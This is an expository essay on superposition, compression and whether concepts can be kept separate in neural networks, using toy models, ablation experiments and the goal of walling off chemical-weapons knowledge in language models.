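# Whether learned representations can be kept separate in compressed neural networks

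## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, adjusts the same set of numbers as it learns grammar, geography, cookery and chemistry. Researchers want to know whether the things it learns stay separate, so that someone could read, change or remove one of them without altering the rest. They have reason to doubt it, because a network has limited room and giving each item its own place takes up a lot of it.

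A model trained on a lot of chemistry learns how molecules react, how to purify a compound and what makes a substance toxic. This knowledge is useful to drug companies, but also to anyone planning to make a chemical weapon. The model's developer would like to keep the general chemistry and restrict access to the weapons knowledge, perhaps to vetted laboratories. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adds that the model should get no worse at anything else. Training a separate model for each group of users would meet these requirements, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) rules that out as too expensive, since every extra group needs another training run. One network therefore has to hold both kinds of knowledge, with some boundary between them.

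It isn't clear that such a boundary exists. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in these fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. This overlap is already present in the text a network learns from. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the margin above chance. General abilities showed no significant drop. When the filter removed more text, most of the damage was to ordinary chemistry and biology. The unfiltered model had barely beaten guessing, though, so there was little hazardous knowledge to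 remove. *Deep Ignorance* reports a stronger result. Its filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood long retraining on text about biological threats, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. The text can therefore be separated better than the shared vocabulary suggests. Even so, Anthropic concedes that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

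### How a network stores what it learns

Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) describes neural networks in terms that still apply. A network consists of simple units, or neurons, each with a number called its activation. Each connection between units also has a number, called its weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection. A unit usually adds up these influences and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice today is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

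Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed after training, so the weights hold the network's knowledge. Hidden units lie between the input and the output, and nobody assigns their roles in advance. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) observe in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and must use the coding supplied by the outside world.

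Training usually works by gradient descent. The program measures the network's error on some examples and calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The procedure doesn't reserve particular weights for particular subjects, so a page on solvents and a page on nerve agents adjust the same weights unless engineers restrict which weights a text can update.

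Researchers use the word "feature" for something a network picks up about its input, such as that a sentence is in French, that a shape is red, or that a passage concerns a poison. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space. This space has one axis for each neuron, and every pattern of activations is a point in it. If two features have directions *w*₁ and *w*₂ and are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, the activation vector is *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂. In a familiar example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that features are directions, but it has not been established for all networks.

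A feature's direction need not run along the axis of a single neuron. Neurons can therefore be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, without the features being mixed, though the two are commonly confused. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features on two neurons, one each. Rotating the whole arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions stay at right angles, and rotating back recovers the original code exactly.

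Capacity is harder to define. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but this doesn't by itself limit how much information the layer can carry. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities called capacity, one of which depends on numerical precision. If each neuron can take 256 distinguishable values, it carries at most 8 bits, and the layer at most 8,000. Finer values would raise this limit, and unlimited precision would remove it. The number of weights also limits how much the network can retain from training, so a network may have too few neurons, too few weights, or both.

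### What compression means here

In general, compression means storing what a network has learned with fewer resources than storing each item separately would take. The word covers three different things, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to another.

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They demonstrated it in a tiny network with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. When all five features were frequently present, the network learned only the two most important. When the features were rare, it kept more than two by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear weakly active.

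A network can also have too few weights to memorise its training data item by item. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, but the schoolbook method of adding columns and carrying takes only a few lines to write down. A network that learns this method needs fewer weights than one that stores the table, and it also gets sums right that were not in its training data. Here the saving comes from regularities in the data, which is why people often discuss compression and generalisation together.

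Engineers can shrink a trained model by pruning, quantisation or distillation. Pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Pruning and quantisation start from existing representations and don't necessarily mix them further, since removing connections could just as well separate two functions. Distillation is different because the smaller network has to form its own representations with less capacity.

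A model can be compressed in some of these respects and not in others. For instance, it may have more weights than it needs to memorise its data but still have layers far narrower than the number of features in the data.

### The argument from compression

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that separate representations come at a price:

(1) Training rewards compact storage when a learner's capacity is limited.

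(2a) Compact storage makes unrelated concepts overlap.

(2b) Compact storage makes related concepts share structure.

(3) If a concept overlaps with another or shares its structure, nobody can change it, remove it or hide it on its own.

Therefore separation must cost efficiency or generalisation.

The argument is plausible, but each step can fail. Training minimises error and doesn't penalise storage unless someone adds a term for it. The pressure towards compactness is therefore indirect. It comes from limited capacity, or from training happening to reach compact solutions. Step 2a depends on how often the features occur together. Step 2b assumes that the learner detects what two concepts have in common, but it could instead learn the same thing twice in different forms without connecting them.

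Step 3 is probably the most doubtful. Whether overlap prevents separate treatment depends on what the person or program reading or editing the representations can correct for. A listener, for example, can follow one of two voices that overlap in a room. The "must" in the conclusion also leaves open how large the sacrifice would be. If keeping chemical weapons separate from the rest of chemistry took one per cent more neurons, the argument would be correct, but the difference would hardly matter to the developer.

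### Packing unrelated things and reusing common ones

Steps 2a and 2b involve quite different mechanisms, but they are easy to confuse because in both cases one neuron is used for several concepts. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by one of the researchers behind the toy-model work, separates them with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In the example, a network has to represent coloured shapes, in four colours and four shapes, with neurons that are either on or off.

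The network could use sixteen neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. A later neuron could then respond to any set of combinations by adding up the right inputs, for example to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles. Alternatively, the network could use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a green square switches on "green" and "square". Olah calls this composition. It is reuse in the sense of step 2b, since the same "green" neuron is used for every green shape. In packing, the extreme form of superposition, the network would assign each combination an arbitrary pattern over just four neurons, as four binary digits can label sixteen objects.

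The code with eight neurons and the code with four both save room, but Olah argues that there is a tradeoff between them. With *m* on-off neurons there are 2^*m* patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2^*n* patterns, so at most *m* features will fit. If only one item ever occurs at a time, each item needs only one pattern, so 2^*m* items will fit. Ten neurons can thus hold ten freely combining features or 1,024 mutually exclusive items, though reading the items back takes a nonlinear step. Trained networks can mix the two strategies because most features are absent most of the time, so many combinations hardly ever occur and their patterns are free for other uses.

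Composition also lets a network immediately apply what it learns about green to green shapes it has never seen. Arbitrary packing does not allow this because it has no shared representation of green, and a weighted sum of the neurons cannot in general pick out the green objects.

Whether two concepts overlap through packing or reuse affects both what can go wrong when someone separates them and what would help. Packing can make unrelated concepts share space, so an edit to what a model knows about nerve agents might upset its Portuguese spelling. More neurons ought to help, since Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition behaves like a noisy imitation of a much larger one, in which the same features wouldn't interfere. More neurons would help less with reuse. Reaction rates matter to both medicines and poisons because both obey the same chemistry, so even a network with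 room to spare has good reason to learn them once. Someone could force it to keep two copies, but then a correction to one would not reach the other. The two losses in the argument's conclusion therefore have different sources. Undoing packing reduces efficiency, and undoing reuse reduces generalisation.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of these ideas were already under discussion in the 1980s. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, revived the old view that the mind contains many fundamentally different mechanisms, and asked which of them might be modules. He listed nine marks of a module. The central one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is informational encapsulation, meaning that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. Visual illusions are the standard example. Two lines of equal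 length, with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, still look unequal to a person who has just measured them. Another mark is that damage can disable one module and spare the others, as when a brain injury destroys the ability to recognise faces and little else. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense, but that the processes that settle what a person believes were not, because any piece of knowledge might be relevant to any other.

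Connectionists modelled the mind with neural networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representation, which uses one unit for each thing, with distributed representation, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit is part of many patterns. Smolensky made distributed representation a founding hypothesis of his approach. He also held that concept-level descriptions are generally incomplete, informal or imprecise, and that only unit-level descriptions can be exact. If he is right, "remove this concept" may not correspond to any exact operation on a network.

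Hinton and colleagues also saw a drawback to separation. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. Because the gorilla pattern is similar, its predictions about gorillas change too. Patterns at right angles to one another would stop all such interference, but they would also stop generalisation, which is the same effect when it is helpful.

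But their example continues in a way that counts against step 3. The network next learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. If each ape's pattern has one part common to all apes and another specific to its species, this new training cancels the link between onions and the common part. The network then applies the fact about onions only to chimpanzees, even though the apes still share most of their representation.

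They also saw no conflict between overlapping patterns and specialised regions in the brain. Completely different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, would each have their own module, and the patterns would overlap within it. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". By that division, chemistry and chemical weapons would fall inside the same module, because they are hardly different kinds of thing.

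## What it means for two representations to be separate

Step 3 of the argument from compression depends on what "separate" means, and the word covers at least five conditions. Two representations can use different neurons. They can use the same neurons but lie along perpendicular directions, or along directions that are merely different. Damage to one can leave the other working. It may also be possible to remove one so thoroughly that the model behaves as if it had never learned it. A network can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so saying that two concepts overlap means little without specifying which condition they fail.

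### Two sums in two neurons

Suppose a network has four inputs and two neurons, where the first neuron adds the first two inputs and the second adds the other two. With inputs of 2, 3, 4 and 6, the activations are 5 and 10. The two sums share no neurons, so switching off the first neuron destroys the first sum and leaves the second intact.

Now rotate the arrangement. The first neuron's activation becomes 0.8 times the first sum minus 0.6 times the second, and the second neuron's becomes 0.6 times the first sum plus 0.8 times the second. The activations are now −2 and 11. Both neurons depend on all four inputs and neither is specialised, but later parts of the network can still recover both sums:

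0.8 × (−2) + 0.6 × 11 = 5

−0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 11 = 10

Switching off either neuron now damages both sums. Without the first neuron the two formulas give 6.6 and 8.8, and without the second they give −1.6 and 1.2. Anyone who tested this network one neuron at a time would conclude that the sums are inseparable. But the first sum lies entirely along the direction (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 5 × (0.8, 0.6), which is (4, 3), from the activations leaves (−6, 8), and from these the formulas give 0 and 10. The first sum is gone and the second is exactly right. (The rotation is harmless only because these neurons do nothing but add. A ReLU on the first neuron would turn −2 into zero and spoil both sums.)

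The directions need not be at right angles. Suppose the first sum lies along (1, 0) and the second along (0.6, 0.8), so that the activations are 11 and 8. A linear map can still give each sum its own neuron, but it can't be a rotation, because rotations preserve angles and these directions are about 53 degrees apart. The second sum is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, and the first is 11 − 0.75 × 8 = 5. Once both are known, either sum's contribution can be subtracted from the activations without changing the other.

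Overlap between the directions makes recovery more sensitive to noise. If the two directions nearly coincided, so that only a tenth of the second lay outside the first, recovering the second sum would mean dividing by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in one activation would then become an error of 1 in the sum. Storing three sums in two neurons is called superposition, and no invertible linear map can then give each sum its own coordinate. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that features can still be recoverable when few are active at once.

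### Three grades of geometric separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn these cases into definitions. They write the activations of a layer with *D* neurons as a vector *h* and multiply it by a *D* × *D* matrix *Q*. They then cut the result, *z* = *Qh*, into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and a residual for everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions in activation space. The grade of separation depends on what *Q* may do:

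- For disjoint neurons, *Q* is a permutation, which only puts the neurons in a different order.
- For orthogonal subspaces, *QᵀQ* = *I*. Such a matrix rotates the space and preserves all lengths and angles.
- For linearly separable subspaces, *Q* is any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, which is the ratio of its largest stretching factor to its smallest. The limit is there to exclude directions that nearly coincide.

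Every permutation is an orthogonal matrix and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so a network that meets a stricter grade also meets the looser ones. The rotated sums above meet the second grade but not the first, and the sums at 53 degrees meet the third but not the second.

These geometric properties don't establish whether the network relies on the subspaces when it computes an answer. To find out, researchers have to damage the subspaces.

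### Double dissociation

The test for separate representations comes from the study of brain injuries. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes two patients with reading problems. One read every regular word and every made-up word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. The other read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. This pattern, in which one injury impairs function A but not B and another impairs B but not A, is called a double dissociation. The first patient alone would be weaker evidence, since irregular words might simply be harder to read.

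Saha and colleagues create the injuries on purpose, which researchers call ablation. They work with recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each time step. At every step a program computes *z* = *Qh*, sets block A to zero, multiplies by the inverse of *Q* and lets the network carry on. It measures accuracy on 500 new trials of each task, then repeats the procedure for block B. From the results it calculates a double dissociation index:

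DDI = max( min(*s*_A, *s*_B) − max(*c*_A, *c*_B), 0 )

Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the accuracy losses that the two ablations cause on their intended tasks, and *c*_A and *c*_B are the losses they cause on the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger unintended loss.

In one of their experiments, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time and had to judge one or the other, depending on a cue. Intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both. Ablating the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion to 50.8% and on colour to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace cut accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. Subtracting the larger side effect, 3.6 points, from the smaller intended loss, 31.4 points, gives an index of about 0.28. The scale runs to 1, but guessing scores 50% on this task, so the index would be only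 about 0.37 even if each ablation reduced its intended judgement to guessing and left the other at 87.2%.

### What the recurrent networks showed

The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons, each of which had learned eleven tasks to above 95% accuracy. Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports the stronger of two stimuli. They trained *Q* together with two simple readouts, so that each block would contain enough information for its own task.

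Some of the networks used softplus neurons, which apply a smoothed version of the ReLU, and others used tanh neurons, which squeeze their summed input into the range from −1 to 1. In the softplus networks, the activity of 74% of neurons varied mostly during just one of the two tasks, against 30% in the tanh networks. Yang and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast and concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure.

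| Network and pair of functions | By neurons | By rotation | By linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

In the tanh networks, ablating the most specialised neurons for each task harmed the other task so much that the index was zero. Even a search for a better assignment of neurons to tasks reached only 0.08. Rotation revealed a double dissociation in the same networks, and a general linear map revealed a stronger one. The motion and colour networks failed the test by neurons and by rotation at every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions, and passed only with a general linear map. The three grades of separation are therefore distinct in trained networks as well as in theory.

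In the softplus row, the reported score for linear maps is lower than the score for rotations. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear score can't be lower than the best rotation score. The search evidently doesn't always find the best *Q*, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Even so, some low scores are hard to explain by bad luck. Saha and colleagues also tested pairs of tasks that share computation. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli with or without a delay. In the other, the second task added distracting stimuli that the network had to ignore. Across all the linear settings they tried, the best index was about 0.05 for the softplus networks and nearly zero for the tanh networks.

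A representation can also be geometrically separate without having much effect on the network's decisions. In the motion and colour networks, linear regression found one direction that predicted the motion evidence well (*R*² = 0.77) and another that predicted colour (*R*² = 0.76). The two directions were almost exactly at right angles, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The decisions depended on larger subspaces of around 15 dimensions.

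Separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions either. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two densely connected halves with few connections between them. The halves took on different functions only when those connections were extremely sparse. With even a moderate number, both halves contributed to both functions.

### Images and language

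Saha and colleagues then looked for separate subspaces in existing vision and language models. Here they measured retrieval, finding which other images or sentences lie closest to a given one within a subspace, and did not ablate anything.

For vision, they rendered photographs in the styles of different paintings. The test set had 100 scenes in 100 styles, so each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. They trained *Q* to group images by content in one subspace and by style in the other. In Swin Base, an image-recognition model, reordering the neurons barely separated content from style. An image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 1.1 times as often as its 99 nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3.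 Most other vision models behaved similarly. The exceptions were the ResNets, an older family, in which even a linear map barely separated content from style.

For language, they tried to separate syntax, the grammatical structure of a sentence, from semantics, its meaning. They paired each of 627 sentences with 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences that had the same structure but different words. A well-separated semantic subspace should be bad at finding the sentence with matching structure. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the semantic subspace found it 67% as often as the syntactic subspace did with reordered neurons, 15% as often with a rotation, and 6% as often with a linear map. The syntactic subspace found the paraphrase 84% as often as the semantic one did with reordered neurons, and about a third as often with a rotation or a linear map.

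These results establish that the two kinds of information can be read from different subspaces. Nobody removed the syntactic subspace and checked whether the model then wrote ungrammatical sentences that still made sense, and the regression directions in the motion and colour networks are a reason not to assume that it would. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes a little closer to such a test. Removing the directions associated with a sentence's meaning left its similarity to sentences of the same structure largely intact, but removing the directions associated with its structure reduced its similarity to sentences of the same meaning, perhaps because the order of nouns and verbs helps determine who did what to whom. The dissociation is therefore one-way, and like the earlier results it concerns the model's activations, not what the model writes.

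There is causal evidence from larger language models, but for a coarser division. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most by comparing pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the other problem in the pair and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective, with drops of 20.4% within the domain and less than 0.5% outside it. Social reasoning neurons were much less selective, with drops of 7.9% and 2.0%.

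This is separation by neurons, the strictest geometric kind, and it held in both directions for all four domains. It is less relevant to separating syntax from semantics, because the language domain included tests of both grammar and word meaning. Arithmetic and grammar are also less closely related than chemistry and chemical weapons.

### Does the search find modules or create them?

A matrix *Q* for 256 neurons has 65,536 entries, and the program adjusts them until the blocks do what the researchers want. This process might impose a division that the network doesn't use. This is especially a concern in the vision and language experiments, because the training objective acts on separate blocks from the start. That guarantees two subspaces, so only their contents count as a finding.

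Such a search does find whatever it looks for if the map is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some non-linear map will match any neural network to any algorithm for the task. They also trained non-linear maps on untrained language models with random weights, using the task of working out from a short story which of two people receives an object. When they altered the algorithm's supposed variables inside the model, its answers changed as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to this only when the model was fully trained. *Q* therefore has diagnostic value only because of the restriction to linear maps.

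Linear methods can also give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that editing a subspace can change a model's output as expected even when the model doesn't store the feature there, because the edit activates a normally dormant pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on networks where the supposed structure cannot exist, for example those with random weights, shuffled labels or incomplete training.

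Saha and colleagues ran several such controls. In ten motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same stretching factors and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled targets. Shuffling the labels in Swin Base also reduced the separation of content and style to chance. Finally, they tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category. The method failed, as it should, because the content determines the category.

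If the method were creating modules that the recurrent networks didn't have, I would expect it to have scored far higher on the shuffled targets and on the tasks that share computation. The procedure does inflate the scores somewhat, because every 100 rounds the program rated the current *Q* by a stand-in for the index and kept the best version. But choosing the best of about twenty versions is unlikely to raise a score from 0.01 to 0.26.

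The controls don't include an untrained network. This hardly matters for the recurrent networks, since a network that performs at chance has no accuracy to lose and so cannot show a double dissociation. It matters more for the vision models, because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about colours and outlines, so a linear map might partly separate style from content in an untrained network. Some of the vision maps also had condition numbers around 10,000, which suggests that they relied on directions that were very weak or nearly identical.

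### From dissociation to removal

A double dissociation doesn't prove that the network contains a module for each function. Plaut, in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), found one between concrete and abstract words in a network that had no part dedicated to either. The network converted a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation, with extra "clean-up" units to correct approximate meanings. Both kinds of word used the clean-up units and the connections from the spelling, but Bullinaria explains that concrete words had richer meanings and depended more on the clean-up units. Damage to those units therefore hurt concrete words most, while damage to the connections from the spelling hurt abstract words most. Bullinaria also found that very small networks can produce dissociations by accident, when a single neuron carries so much that it acts as a module. Nick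 Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for finding modules.

This objection is serious for psychologists, who want to infer the hidden structure of a mind from its failures. But a developer may only want to disable one ability and spare another. An ablation that does this is useful whether or not the affected part counts as a module.

Ablation cannot fully remove what a model has learned. After full removal, the model would behave like one that had never learned it, even when someone tries to teach it again. In the example with two sums, the neurons still compute the first sum before it is subtracted, so it returns as soon as the subtraction stops. Larger networks can recover in a similar way. Bullinaria notes that damaged networks relearn quickly because much of the information survives the damage. A network that had never learned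 the task would take longer, so tests of unlearning in language models use the speed of relearning to distinguish the two cases.

Information can also survive outside the ablated subspace. In the motion and colour networks, ablating the residual block cut accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so the block held something that both tasks needed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the opposite problem, where an ablation has no visible effect because a redundant pathway takes over. Double dissociation therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will pass the test of removal.

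### What becomes of step 3

Step 3 contains two claims. The first is that nobody can treat a concept separately if it overlaps with another, and the second is that nobody can do so if it shares structure with another. The tanh networks are a counterexample to the first claim, at least if "treat separately" means disabling one function while the network runs. Their tasks overlapped so thoroughly in the neurons that no choice of neurons would separate them, but a linear map did. The results fit the second claim better, because when two tasks shared a computation, no map that the researchers tried could disable one task and leave the other intact.

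The counterexample also comes from networks with spare capacity. They had 256 neurons for eleven tasks, and the motion and colour networks needed only about 15 dimensions for each judgement. Finding separate subspaces is harder when a network must store more features than it has dimensions.

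## How limited room makes unrelated concepts overlap

Step 2a of the argument from compression assumes that training a network with limited room makes unrelated concepts overlap. Most later work on superposition builds on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which is simple enough that we can calculate when a network does better to let features overlap than to drop some of them.

### The toy model

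Each input to the model is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network has to pass the list through a layer with only *m* dimensions and reproduce it on the other side. A matrix *W* turns the input *x* into the activations *h* = *Wx*, and column *W*ᵢ of this matrix is the direction of feature *i*. The transposed matrix turns the activations back into *n* numbers. The network then adds an adjustable constant, or bias, to each number and applies a ReLU:

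*x*′ = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the average of

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, which the researchers choose. Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's estimate of feature *i* is

|*W*ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ

The first term is the signal. The sum is cross-talk from the other active features, and it vanishes only if *W*ᵢ is at right angles to all of their directions.

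Without the ReLU, the harm from cross-talk always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature, so the best network keeps the *m* most important features and ignores the others. With the ReLU, an active feature can push the estimate of an absent one below zero without causing an error, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive cross-talk too, though it also shrinks the estimates of features that are present. Most of the remaining error arises when several features are active at once, which seldom happens when features are rare.

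### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, which can be solved by hand, two equally important features share a single dimension. Each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and when active its value is uniform between 0 and 1.

The network could use the dimension for the first feature and always output the mean of the second, which is *p*/2. It would then reproduce the first feature without error, and its mean squared error on the second would be that feature's variance. The variance is the mean of the feature's square minus the square of its mean, or *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

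Alternatively, the network could point the two features in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. It then estimates the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If only one feature is active, both estimates are correct. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, the activation is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. When both features are active, each error equals the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, there are two such errors, and both features are active with probability *p*², so the expected total squared error is *p*²/3.

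| Probability *p* | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of overlapping both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 |
| 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 1.00 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |

Overlap gives a lower loss whenever *p* is below 4/7. It reduces the loss by about 95% at *p* = 0.05, but quadruples it when both features are always active.

The advantage depends entirely on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that, for features that are either on or off, the best linear estimate of either feature from *x*₁ − *x*₂ leaves half of its variance unexplained, however rare the features are. The same holds here, so with a linear readout the two errors would add up to exactly the error from dropping one feature. A researcher who looked for either feature with a linear probe would therefore get a mediocre score, although the network recovers both almost perfectly.

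### Which features have to share

With three features and two dimensions, the network has to pair two of the features in one dimension. If all three are equally important, pairing features *i* and *j* adds a third of the probability that both are active to the loss. Suppose one feature is active half the time and the other two 5% of the time, all independently. Pairing the two rare features adds 0.0008. Pairing the frequent one with a rare one adds 0.0083, ten times as much, so the frequent feature gets its own dimension.

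Importance also affects which features overlap. If all features are equally frequent, the loss from making two of them share a dimension is proportional to the sum of their importances, so the two least important features share one. A feature can also be too unimportant to represent at all. With two features and one dimension, where each feature is active 30% of the time and one is a tenth as important as the other, dropping the minor feature gives a loss of 0.008 and overlapping them gives 0.017. If both are active only 5% of the time, overlapping gives the lower loss.

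Trained networks roughly follow this arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, overlapping it with another, and giving it its own dimension. In a larger network, with five dimensions and 20 features of decreasing importance, the less important features overlapped first as the researchers made all the features rarer, and the most important ones overlapped last.

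The same reasoning explains why overlap should mainly affect unrelated concepts. Two features that never occur together can point in opposite directions without interfering with each other. Nerve agents and Portuguese spelling seldom appear in the same passage, so a network could represent them this way with few errors. It would make frequent errors if it did the same with nerve agents and reaction rates, which often appear together. Shi and colleagues report that features that are often active together may instead get separate directions, or directions that point partly the same way and help to reconstruct each other.

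How many features interfere with one another depends on how the network arranges them. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs (two features in one dimension) over a wide range of sparsity. At other sparsities it formed triangles (three features in two dimensions), pentagons (five in two) or tetrahedra (four in three). These groups often lay at right angles to one another, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its group. This would make it easier to edit a single feature, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that the regular shapes are partly a product of their toy model, and a variant by Scherlis and colleagues sometimes favours one large block in which far more features overlap.

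### The least possible overlap

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can overlap much less than in these small examples. The Welch bound gives the minimum. If *d* directions of length 1 lie in *m* dimensions, and *d* is greater than *m*, then at least one pair must have a cosine, positive or negative, of size

√[(*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))]

or more. The proof takes a few lines. Write the cosines of all pairs into a *d* × *d* table, *WᵀW*. Its diagonal consists of ones, so its eigenvalues add up to *d*. At most *m* of them are not zero, because the directions span only *m* dimensions. The squares of all the entries in the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the *m* eigenvalues are equal, and then comes to *d*²/*m*. Subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal leaves at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* for the *d*(*d* − 1) other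 entries. Their average square is therefore at least (*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1)), and the largest can't be below the average.

For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, the squared cosines between different directions must add up to at least 9,000 over 999,000 ordered pairs. At least one pair must therefore have a cosine of about 0.095 or more in absolute value, which is an angle of at most 84.6 degrees or at least 95.4 degrees. With a million directions, the bound rises only to 0.1. Adding features thus barely raises the minimum overlap, while reducing it tenfold takes a layer with about a hundred times as many dimensions.

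Even small overlaps between features, such as a cosine of 0.1, add up when many features are active at once. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical interference at about √(*k*/*m*) when *k* features with random directions are active in *m* dimensions. In 100 dimensions, that is 0.1 for one active feature and 0.5 for 25, which is enough to make an absent on-off feature look half present. The number of features active at once limits such a layer much more than the number it stores.

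A more powerful method of reading features from a layer can tolerate more active features at once. According to results collected by Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that is accurate for every combination of *k* active features needs a width that grows nearly as *k*². A program that searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the activations needs a width that grows only roughly as *k*, if the directions are suitable. But no method can recover information that the layer has lost. For example, if three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and are equally active, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as if none were present.

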